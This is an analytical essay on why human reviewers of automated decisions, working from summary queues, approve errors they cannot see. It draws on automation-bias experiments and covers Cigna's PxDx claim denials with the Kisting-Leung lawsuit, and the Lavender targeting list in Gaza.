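# Human review of AI decisions through summary queues: why supervisors approve outcomes they cannot inspect

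## What a summary queue is and how errors pass through it

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system proposes or makes a decision and a person has to approve it, either before it takes effect or soon afterwards. Insurers, armed forces, welfare offices, hospitals and software companies all use some form of review, and the usual reasoning is that the person will stop the system's wrong decisions. In many workplaces, the reviewer works from a summary queue instead of the full file. A summary queue is a list of automated decisions awaiting approval, each shown as a score, a label, a draft or a few lines of text. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna, for example, approved claim denials in batches.

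The reviewer is the person who must approve the decision. The underlying record is the evidence on which the decision should rest, such as a patient's file, an image, a case history or a piece of code. The reviewer overrides the system when she rejects or changes what it proposed. Her approval rate, the share of all queued decisions she approves, is easy to confuse with her catch rate, the share of the system's wrong decisions she stops or corrects. Her approval rate would be very high if the system were nearly always right, but also if she approved every decision without checking it.

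### From the record to the click

In a hypothetical case, a patient asks her insurer to pay for a drug that costs more than the usual one. Page 31 of her 40-page file contains a letter in which her doctor reports that the usual drug gave her a severe rash. Because of that letter, the insurer should pay.

Suppose the insurer's system works from coded fields for age, diagnosis, the drug requested and earlier prescriptions. The letter is free text with no field of its own, so the system drops it before calculating anything. The system then uses the fields to compute a number, say a 0.91 probability that the claim fails the insurer's criteria. The number doesn't show which fields produced it or how much of the file was left out. A rule labels every claim above 0.8 "deny", so claims at 0.81 and 0.99 look the same. A template adds the explanation "Usual drug not taken for the required period",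 which is true but omits that the patient stopped taking it after four days because of the rash.

The claim now enters the queue as one of 400 rows and looks the same as the rows nobody would dispute. The reviewer reads the row, finds it coherent and approves it. The log records her name and the time. Unless the software also records which files she opened, an auditor cannot later tell whether she read page 31 or only the label.

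The summary could not have restored the missing letter, because the software composed it from the system's fields and output, and neither contained the letter. This follows from a general result in information theory, the data-processing inequality: a step that works only on the product of an earlier step cannot recover what the earlier step discarded. The letter's absence both caused the system's error and made the summary look sound. A summary of this kind can expose a contradiction among the fields, such as a child's age beside a drug for the elderly, but it usually won't reveal an error caused by missing evidence. A summary that draws on the whole record can do better if its writer, human or machine, picks out the page that matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a similar claim that reviewing only the outputs of software agents that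 carry out long tasks does not reliably catch their errors.

### Why a reviewer misses an error

In the invented case, the summary did not show the error. A reviewer may also lack the time to open the record, even though one look at page 31 would resolve the case. Or she may open it, read the letter and still approve the denial, assuming the system must have allowed for such letters. These failures need different remedies, because warning a reviewer against deference will not help if she never saw the evidence, and if she saw it and deferred anyway, the summary was not the problem.

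Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it automation bias. It can lead to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong suggestion despite available evidence against it. In laboratory studies, that evidence is on the screen. In a queue, it may sit in a file that the reviewer has access to but no time to open when she handles 400 cases a day, and it is not obvious that her approval then counts as bias. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that omission errors with alerting tools may come from complex reasoning under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool, even though "complacency" often seems the natural explanation.

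### The catch rate

A simple formula keeps these causes apart:

c = o·d + (1 − o)·v·g

Here c is the catch rate, o is the share of records that the reviewer opens, and d is the probability that she detects an error in an opened record. In unopened records, v is the share of errors that show in the summary, and g is the probability that she notices one that does. Both d and g should count only errors she acts on, so that deference lowers them just as inattention does. The formula also assumes that she is no more likely to open a record with a wrong decision than one with a right decision.

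Suppose a reviewer has six hours to get through 400 decisions, of which eight (2%) are wrong. She opens 60 records and spends five minutes on each, which takes five hours and leaves about 11 seconds for each of the other 340 decisions. So o is 60/400, or 0.15. Let d be 0.8, which makes her a good reader of files, and let v be 0.25 and g be 0.5. Then c = 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.23, so she catches about 1.8 of the eight errors. On average, the eight errors end up as follows.

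| What happens to the error | Expected number out of 8 |
|---|---|
| She opens the record and catches it | 0.96 |
| She opens the record and misses it or defers | 0.24 |
| The record stays closed, the summary shows the error, she catches it | 0.85 |
| The record stays closed, the summary shows the error, she passes over it | 0.85 |
| The record stays closed and the summary does not show the error | 5.10 |

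Of the 6.2 errors that get through, 5.1 were never visible to her, which is why urging her to concentrate achieves so little here. With perfect attention to every summary (g = 1), she would catch about 2.7 of the eight errors. To catch one more error, she would have to open about 74 more records, which would take about six hours. If she opened all 400, she would catch 6.4 errors, but it would take more than 33 hours.

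She could catch more wrong decisions without opening more records if the queue gave a reliable sign of doubt. If half of the wrong decisions were then among the 60 records she opened, o in the formula, which strictly means the share of *wrong* decisions that she opens, would rise to 0.5, and she would catch about 3.7. Converting the score to a label removed such a sign from the insurer's queue above.

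Her approval rate shows almost none of this. If she overrides no correct decisions, she approves about 99.5% of the queue. A reviewer who caught every error would approve 98%, and one who clicked without reading would approve 100%. The difference between perfect review and no review is only two percentage points, and the perfect reviewer's rate rises by one point on a day when the system makes four errors instead of eight. A reviewer who overrides two correct decisions and catches no errors also approves 99.5%. To measure the catch rate, an organisation has to know which decisions were wrong, for instance by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the queue and tracking whether reviewers catch them.

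Claims about safety also depend on how many records the reviewer examines. A system that errs in 2% of cases, backed by a reviewer who spots 80% of the errors in the records they examine, will let through errors in 0.4% of cases only if the reviewer examines every record. If the reviewer catches only 23% of all errors, the figure is about 1.5%, not far below the error rate of the system alone.

### Experiments on following the machine

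The example uses invented values for d and g. The field's founding experiments suggest that these values can be low even when the evidence is clearly visible.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of them in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported the results to the industry, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, sets out the design. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, each a little over eight minutes long, on a desktop computer that showed everything on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid missed six events and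 gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The wrong instructions did more damage still: students followed 3.92 of the six, or 65%, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. (The discussion in Skitka's report puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but her own averages imply 59%.)

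In the same experiment, the aid improved overall performance even though it created errors that hardly occurred without it. Aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. The aid itself was right on 88 events, so the students using it did about as well as the machine they were supposed to check. That is a poor result for reviewers, though it would be respectable for people simply using an assistant.

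The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid apparently doesn't explain why they followed it. But the more strongly they agreed that it let them unload responsibility for the gauges and the map, the more errors of both kinds they made. This correlation among about 40 people can't establish cause, though it fits the researchers' explanation, reported by Aviation Today, that people put in less effort when they share a task and that a computer can take the place of a colleague.

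Skitka then tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and some learned in training that they must check every instruction. None of this reduced errors of either kind. Training that explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, lowered the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of events they missed. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from the wider literature that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in novices or experts, in individuals or teams. Skitka's results are consistent with that conclusion, although training did reduce commission errors.

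Experience does not seem to protect people much. Aviation Today reports that professional pilots in a simulated flight received a false message that an engine was on fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, though they answered in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

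### Steady reliability and divided attention

In Skitka's experiments, people disregarded evidence on the screen. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Raja Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues asked when people stop looking at such evidence. They gave 24 adults a flight simulation in which participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The system caught and corrected most of them, and the participants had to catch the rest. For one group, the system's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other group, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

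The group with varying reliability soon caught more than 80% of the failures that the automation left to them. The group with steady reliability stayed far below that throughout the session. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off without warning, and the steady group improved but still did worse than the other group. Whether the steady level was high or low made no significant difference. People whose machine missed seven of every sixteen malfunctions grew as inattentive as people whose machine missed two. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference, and the researchers told everyone to focus on the manual jobs. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people watch a machine in proportion to how often it fails.

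*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal version, covers two experiments with 40 participants. The gap in failure detection between steady and varying reliability opened after about 20 minutes. It vanished when participants only had to monitor, and they then detected failures very efficiently under both conditions. The complacency the experimenters described therefore seems to be, at least in part, a way of rationing attention. People with other work to do pay less attention to the task that seems to need it least.

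### Rare errors

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, which makes them harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this rise in the share of missed targets the prevalence effect.

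The common explanation is that people learn to give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a lower "quitting threshold", meaning that someone who almost never finds anything inspects less of the picture before answering that nothing is there. In the original experiment, correct answers of "no tool" did come much faster when tools were rare. A competing explanation is that part of the effect comes from people pressing "no" so often that they do it by reflex. In one set of experiments, people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response. With realistic X-ray images of luggage, though, the chance to correct did not remove the effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, adds that rarity typically lowers false alarms along with correct detections. In a queue, this would mean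 fewer mistaken overrides as well as fewer caught errors, so a reviewer's small number of overrides could look like accuracy.

People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how often each particular kind appeared. A queue with a 2% error rate may contain dozens of kinds of error, each far rarer than 2%.

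### Bainbridge's ironies

These experiments last hours at most, while a reviewer's job lasts years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described what such long-term work does to a person in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants. She argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator that its designers hoped to eliminate. The designer gives the routine work to the machine and leaves the operator to watch that it works properly and, when it doesn't, to take over or call someone more experienced.

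People are bad at monitoring automated processes. Bainbridge, quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens. People also struggle to take over, because they lose skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge points out that manual skills decay without use, and an operator who only watches gets no practice. Her knowledge of the process suffers too, because such knowledge grows through use and feedback. When she steps in, she must first take time to work out what state the plant is in. This happens when something unusual has occurred, so she needs more skill than an ordinary operator but has had less opportunity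 to acquire it.

The argument implies that d does not stay at 0.8 in a queue. A doctor who has spent five years approving or rejecting the system's verdicts, and has reached few of her own, may open the file to page 31 and no longer see why the letter matters. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to people who supervise AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Their work is a position paper, and they present the evidence on AI agents as still emerging.

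### From the simulator to the queue

None of the participants in the founding experiments approved decisions from a list, and some of the differences matter. In Skitka's simulator, an unanswered gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas a row in a queue stays until someone acts on it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between the older vigilance experiments, in which signals pass by, and screening, in which an image stays until the expert moves on. This helps less than one might hope, since Wolfe's searchers decided when to end each search and still stopped too soon. The number of cases in a queue also limits how long a supervisor can spend on each one.

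The findings on divided attention apply to some reviewers more than others. A reviewer who does nothing but review resembles Parasuraman's participants who only monitored, and they did well. But their gauges showed every malfunction, while a summary may show no sign of an error. A doctor who clears a queue between patients is closer to the participants who had two other tasks, and even a full-time reviewer has to divide her time among 400 cases.

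The prevalence effect has the best support outside the laboratory, at least for images. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a setting where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in ordinary work than in the later reading. Extending this result to written summaries is an inference, since reading a line of text about an insurance claim doesn't involve searching for a shape, but it is plausible because the explanation rests on when people stop looking.

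The findings on deference are the hardest to apply to summary queues. A doctor's letter takes minutes to read and leaves room for argument, whereas a red gauge is unambiguous and takes a second, so deference should be more likely in a queue. Professional training and liability may make it less likely, although the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had both. If we nevertheless assume that a reviewer acts on visible contrary evidence only 35% of the time, as the students did, then d and g both become 0.35 and the reviewer in the example catches one error out of eight.

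Figures for o and v have to come from workplaces rather than laboratory studies. How many records a reviewer opens depends on her workload, and how many errors show in a summary depends on who designed it and from what data.

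## Insurance doctors who approve claim denials in batches

Cigna's doctors approve claim denials that come from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna disputes much of the article, and patients have sued the company. Both sides describe what the software does in similar terms but disagree about what the doctors do before they approve a denial.

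### From billing code to denial letter

PxDx checks bills for treatment the patient has already received. The doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. Cigna lists the diagnoses that it thinks justify each of about 50 cheap tests and procedures. Its web page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* gives the example of vitamin D tests, which Cigna covers for more than 200 diagnosis codes.

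The software looks up the procedure and checks whether the submitted diagnosis is on the list for that procedure. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Once the director signs off on the denial, the patient receives a letter stating that the treatment was not medically necessary. The patient can appeal, or the doctor's office can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code, and the software pays if the new code matches.

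Cigna introduced PxDx to save money. According to ProPublica, a nurse normally screens a claim before a medical director reviews it, and a denial can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars to process. Paying for a cheap test cost Cigna less than reviewing the claim, and for some tests Cigna had been paying every claim without review. PxDx therefore didn't always replace a careful review with a quick one.

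In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it later did so. It estimated in an internal presentation that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The usual review by a nurse and a doctor could have cost more than that. The change saved money only if the doctor's approval took almost no time, so the plan depended on fast reviews, and their speed can't be blamed on careless doctors.

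### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica saw, or about 100 hours for all the doctors together. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed.

A former Cigna doctor described an even faster process. "We literally click and submit," the doctor told ProPublica. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." At that rate of 0.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 denials would take less than 17 hours. This is compatible with the average if the doctor was describing only the clicking and the average includes the time between batches. Neither rate leaves time to read the details of a claim.

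At five minutes per file, reading the patients' files for all 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 74 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna also gave its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each of them had handled. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that these numbers were total denials, and Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about them. If the former doctors are right, the spreadsheet counted each director's denials but did not show whether the director had stopped any wrong ones.

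### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the press release *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments*, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx exists to speed up payments to doctors. On its web page, the company adds that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna claims. Cigna argues that nobody goes without care because of PxDx, since the patient has already had the treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them for a denied test. It also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it administers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

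Cigna gave its fullest account of the doctors' role in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side of a lawsuit over PxDx set out its case. Cigna says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. It says they could work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflected the medical literature. Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says the evidence will show this, but offers no figure of its own. It adds that its letters explain the reason for each denial and how to appeal, and that medical directors "can and would overturn" a denial if an appeal supplied evidence that the treatment was necessary.

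The 94% figure is of little use for judging the doctors' review, because it counts claims that never reach a doctor. The summary queue consists of the other 6%. Judging the review requires knowing how many of the proposed denials in that queue the doctors overrode, and neither the press release nor the web page gives that number.

Cigna's list of what its directors reviewed does not include the patient's file. Former employees also say that directors did not see patient records. The two accounts therefore differ less than they appear to, since in both the director decides from the claim and the policy. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

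The speed may also be less damning than it looks. With about 50 procedures on the list, a director would see the same pairs of codes repeatedly. Once she has decided that a particular diagnosis does not justify a vitamin D test, she learns nothing new from the next thousand claims with the same two codes, and could reasonably approve their denials together. But she would then be reviewing the rule, which she could do once a year without signing any denials. She would not find out whether any of those thousand patients had a good reason for the test.

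In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm but admits using it "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a fixed procedure, although it involves no machine learning. This simplicity should help a director review a PxDx mismatch, because the director can see exactly which pair of codes caused it.

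### Errors that the codes cannot show

How many errors the doctors could have caught depends on what counts as an error. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. If a denial is correct whenever the diagnosis code is missing from Cigna's list, software that compares codes will rarely be wrong and the doctor has little to catch. But if denying any test a patient needed counts as an error, there could be many errors, and doctors could not detect most of them from the codes.

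| Possible error | What would reveal it | Could the director see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software's list omits a diagnosis that the published policy covers | The diagnosis code and the policy | Yes, if she compares them |
| The doctor's office entered a code that makes no sense for the procedure | The two codes | Yes, though not what the right code would be |
| The office entered a plausible but wrong code | The doctor's notes | No |
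| The code is right but too general to show why the patient needed the test | The patient's symptoms and history | No |
| The policy is sound in general but doesn't suit this patient | The file and medical judgement | No |

The doctor's office can fix a wrong or imprecise code by resubmitting the claim. That corrects the payment, but somebody outside Cigna has to notice the problem and do the work. Cigna says its directors are available to discuss a denial with the treating doctor for this purpose.

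Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which a blood test confirmed in the autumn of 2021. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test, and the denial letter carried the signature of the director who denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a patient can hardly document a deficiency before being tested. Van Terheyden then took the case to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

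RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that nobody outside the case knows which diagnosis codes the doctor submitted with the blood test. If the doctor's office left out a code that Cigna covers, the software correctly reported a mismatch and the mistake was in the claim. Even so, the first director could not distinguish a patient with a badly coded claim from one who didn't need the test. The second Cigna doctor's letter referred to the patient's records, so the first appeal evidently drew on them, but it still ended in a denial. Giving a reviewer the file does not help if she applies a rule that makes its evidence irrelevant.

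In the catch-rate formula, o was zero or close to it at Cigna, so doctors could catch few errors beyond those that showed in the codes. A doctor who approves 50 claims in ten seconds will miss most of those too.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of missed errors

The success rate of appeals would not show how many wrong denials the doctors approved, because most denials are probably never appealed. ProPublica found a corporate document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would mean 15,000 appeals from 300,000 denials. Neither ProPublica nor Cigna gives the share of appeals that succeeded.

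Suppose half of the 15,000 appeals succeeded. Cigna would then have reversed 7,500 denials, or 2.5% of the 300,000 total. If everyone with a wrongful denial appealed, the error rate would be 2.5%. If the people who did not appeal had equally good cases, it would be 50%, or 150,000 wrong denials. The number of successful appeals is therefore not enough to determine the error rate.

People who appeal are also probably not typical. Patients with strong cases have more reason to try, so the success rate of appeals is too high an estimate for everyone else. But patients whose doctors are in Cigna's network may never receive a bill, which leaves them no reason to appeal even if the denial was wrong. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, told ProPublica that insurers know when "patients will grumble but still write a check". Even van Terheyden, who was a doctor himself,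 needed two rounds of appeals to get his denial overturned.

Appeal outcomes can also mislead. Van Terheyden's first appeal would count as proof that the original denial was right. A claim that Cigna pays after the doctor's office changes the code may not count as an appeal at all. An appeal that succeeds because the patient sends in new records shows that the denial was wrong, but the first doctor could not have recognised that from the codes.

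At the estimated 5% appeal rate, patients would appeal 15,000 of the 300,000 denials. If 30,000 denials were wrong, those appeals could reverse at most half of them, and only if every appeal contested a wrongful denial and succeeded. To learn the error rate, Cigna would need independent doctors to read the files for a random sample of denials.

### The button ruling

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. By the first major ruling there were six plaintiffs, all members of health plans that Cigna administered. They claimed under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, that Cigna had withheld benefits it owed them and had breached its fiduciary duty (its legal duty to follow the plans and act in the members' interest). They also claimed that Cigna had violated California's Unfair Competition Law.

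In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) argued that none of the six plaintiffs had shown that a denial broke the terms of their plan, and that PxDx had never processed the claims of three of them. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the motion in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March.

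The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed them to amend the complaint, but they chose not to. Cigna later said in the scheduling report that the judge had found the plaintiffs could point to nothing in their plans that prohibits a system like PxDx. That goes further than this part of the order, which concerns only missing coverage terms.

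The judge sided with Cigna on the three disputed plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the policy, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs had no contrary evidence, so the judge found no genuine dispute and held that the three could not sue over PxDx. They had only suspected that the system handled their claims, and Cigna held the records that could settle the matter.

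The fiduciary claim survived for the other three. They alleged that their plans promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions, since the complaint described doctors using PxDx to deny claims. The judge disagreed, writing that even if the law gave Cigna as much freedom as possible to interpret the plans, it could not read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

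The judge let the state-law claim proceed for two of the three plaintiffs. California requires a licensed clinician to make such denials, and he wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

The ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way, because a judge deciding whether a complaint can go forward assumes that its factual allegations are true. The 1.2 seconds in the order come from the complaint, which took them from ProPublica, so the order does not independently confirm the figure. Only the finding about the three plaintiffs whose claims had not gone through PxDx rested on evidence. The judge did decide, at least for this stage of the case, that a doctor's click on a machine's decision does not satisfy a plan that promises a decision by a doctor.

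Both sides now have evidence that could test the allegation. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers have also begun questioning its staff under oath, in sessions shared with the lawyers in *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut. The filing lists the dates of these sessions but doesn't describe the contents of the documents or testimony, so it neither confirms nor corrects the reported speed.

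One of the three remaining plaintiffs, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That leaves Samantha Dababneh, whose denied claim was for a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch, who had spinal injections for a pinched nerve. Only Dababneh still has the state-law claim.

On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Hoff (2026) reports in the legal news service Law360 that they argue a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Cigna has argued since 2025 that the claims differ too much for that, because each service has its own coverage policy and the reasons for denial vary. The plaintiffs say that PxDx treated everyone alike. Stressing the details of each claim makes it harder for Cigna to defend a review that left most of those details out. Both sides proposed giving Cigna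 until January 2027 to respond, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### When the file is open, and when there is no AI

Cigna's doctors reportedly lacked the evidence to disagree with the software, but staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the large American insurer UnitedHealth, could consult patients' files. NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers expected staff to keep stays close to the forecast. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. If STAT's account is right, access to the files would not have helped much, because an employee who found good reasons for a longer stay would have had to miss her target to act on them.

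The American "robo-signing" affair of 2010 exposed a similar practice that did not involve AI. To repossess a home through the courts, a mortgage company often had to file a sworn statement in which an employee confirmed the details of the debt from personal knowledge of the records. Employees at several large companies admitted signing these statements in bulk without checking the records. The statements reached them ready to sign, much as denials reach a medical director, and the courts relied on the signature as proof that somebody had checked the records. Several companies suspended repossessions that autumn while they reviewed their paperwork.

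## Officers who approve targets from a machine-made list

A person whom an army wrongly lists as a militant gets no notice and no appeal, so officers have to catch the error before the strike. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, describes how officers approved names from a machine-made list early in the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published it jointly in April 2024. It relies on the testimony of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked first-hand with the army's AI tools for finding targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject their account.

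### How a name reached the list

According to the officers, a program called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned the characteristics of known members from surveillance data and looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't mention Lavender but gives examples of characteristics a program like it could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

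The computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock published a legal analysis of Lavender in June 2026. In an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), Rehak calls Lavender's method positive-unlabeled learning. The program starts with data on a few confirmed militants and many people whose status is unknown, then measures how closely each person's data resemble the militants' data. Such resemblance is weak evidence that someone is a militant, and the officers said Lavender sometimes marked militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers with similar communication patterns, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

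A person became a potential target when their rating passed a threshold, and the army changed that threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described constant pressure to produce more targets and said that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the list held 37,000 people, a number that depended on where the army set the threshold and how broadly it defined a militant. The army did not strike everyone on the list.

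### What a 10% error rate leaves unknown

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why a name was on them. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that the error rate of about 10% comes from sources describing an internal assessment, not from an independent audit.

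Suppose the sample contained 400 names and 40 were wrong. Allowing for chance, the error rate for the whole list of 37,000 would probably lie between 7% and 13%, which is about 2,600 to 4,800 wrong names. A bigger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't identify any wrong names outside the sample. An officer looking at one man's entry would know only that about one entry in ten was wrong. The rating might help a little, since names just above the threshold are presumably wrong more often, but it couldn't distinguish a militant from a civilian with the same rating.

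The 10% also applies only to the list that the staff sampled. For example, a list of 20,000 names with a 10% error rate would contain 2,000 errors. If the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 weaker matches, a quarter of them wrong, the error rate for the whole list would rise to about 17%. The war itself could also have raised the error rate, because people who flee their homes change addresses and often phones, which makes them look more like the militants in the data.

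The officers said the sample tested whether Lavender had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civilian government, so it may not have measured whether that person was a fighter. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample defined affiliation as loosely, they would have counted a police officer as a correct result. The share of people on the list who were not fighters could then have been well above 10%.

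### Checking that the target was a man

The officers said that for suspected junior militants, they checked Lavender's choice only by confirming that the target was male. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, and that it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Twenty seconds is far longer than the 1.2 seconds reported for Cigna's doctors, and it was plenty of time to check whether a target was male.

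B. checked whether the target was a man, but he needed to know whether the target belonged to an armed group. An officer can check the first immediately from a short recording, while establishing the second can take hours of work and several sources. Psychologists use the term attribute substitution for a similar habit in everyday judgement, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face, usually without noticing. B. did notice, and by his account the easy check became the protocol once officers had concluded that Lavender was usually right. A warning about automation bias would not have helped him much, because he was doing what the protocol required.

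The check could catch an error only if a woman was using the phone, such as the militant's wife. If he had given it to his son, his brother or some other man, the officer would hear a male voice and approve the target. B. said that such handovers happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. If he is right, even a perfect check of every name would have missed more than half of the errors. That would be more than 1,850 of 3,700 wrong names, assuming that the sample counted errors before this check.

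To find those names, an officer would have needed evidence that distinguishes a militant from a man who merely resembles one. If a phone had changed hands, an older recording of the militant's voice might have been enough. B. already had part of the underlying record, because he was listening to a voice, and he could have compared it with the older recording to check whether this was the same man. To recognize a relative or a police officer, he would have needed to see which characteristics had raised the rating, and whether any source besides the phone data placed the man in an armed unit.

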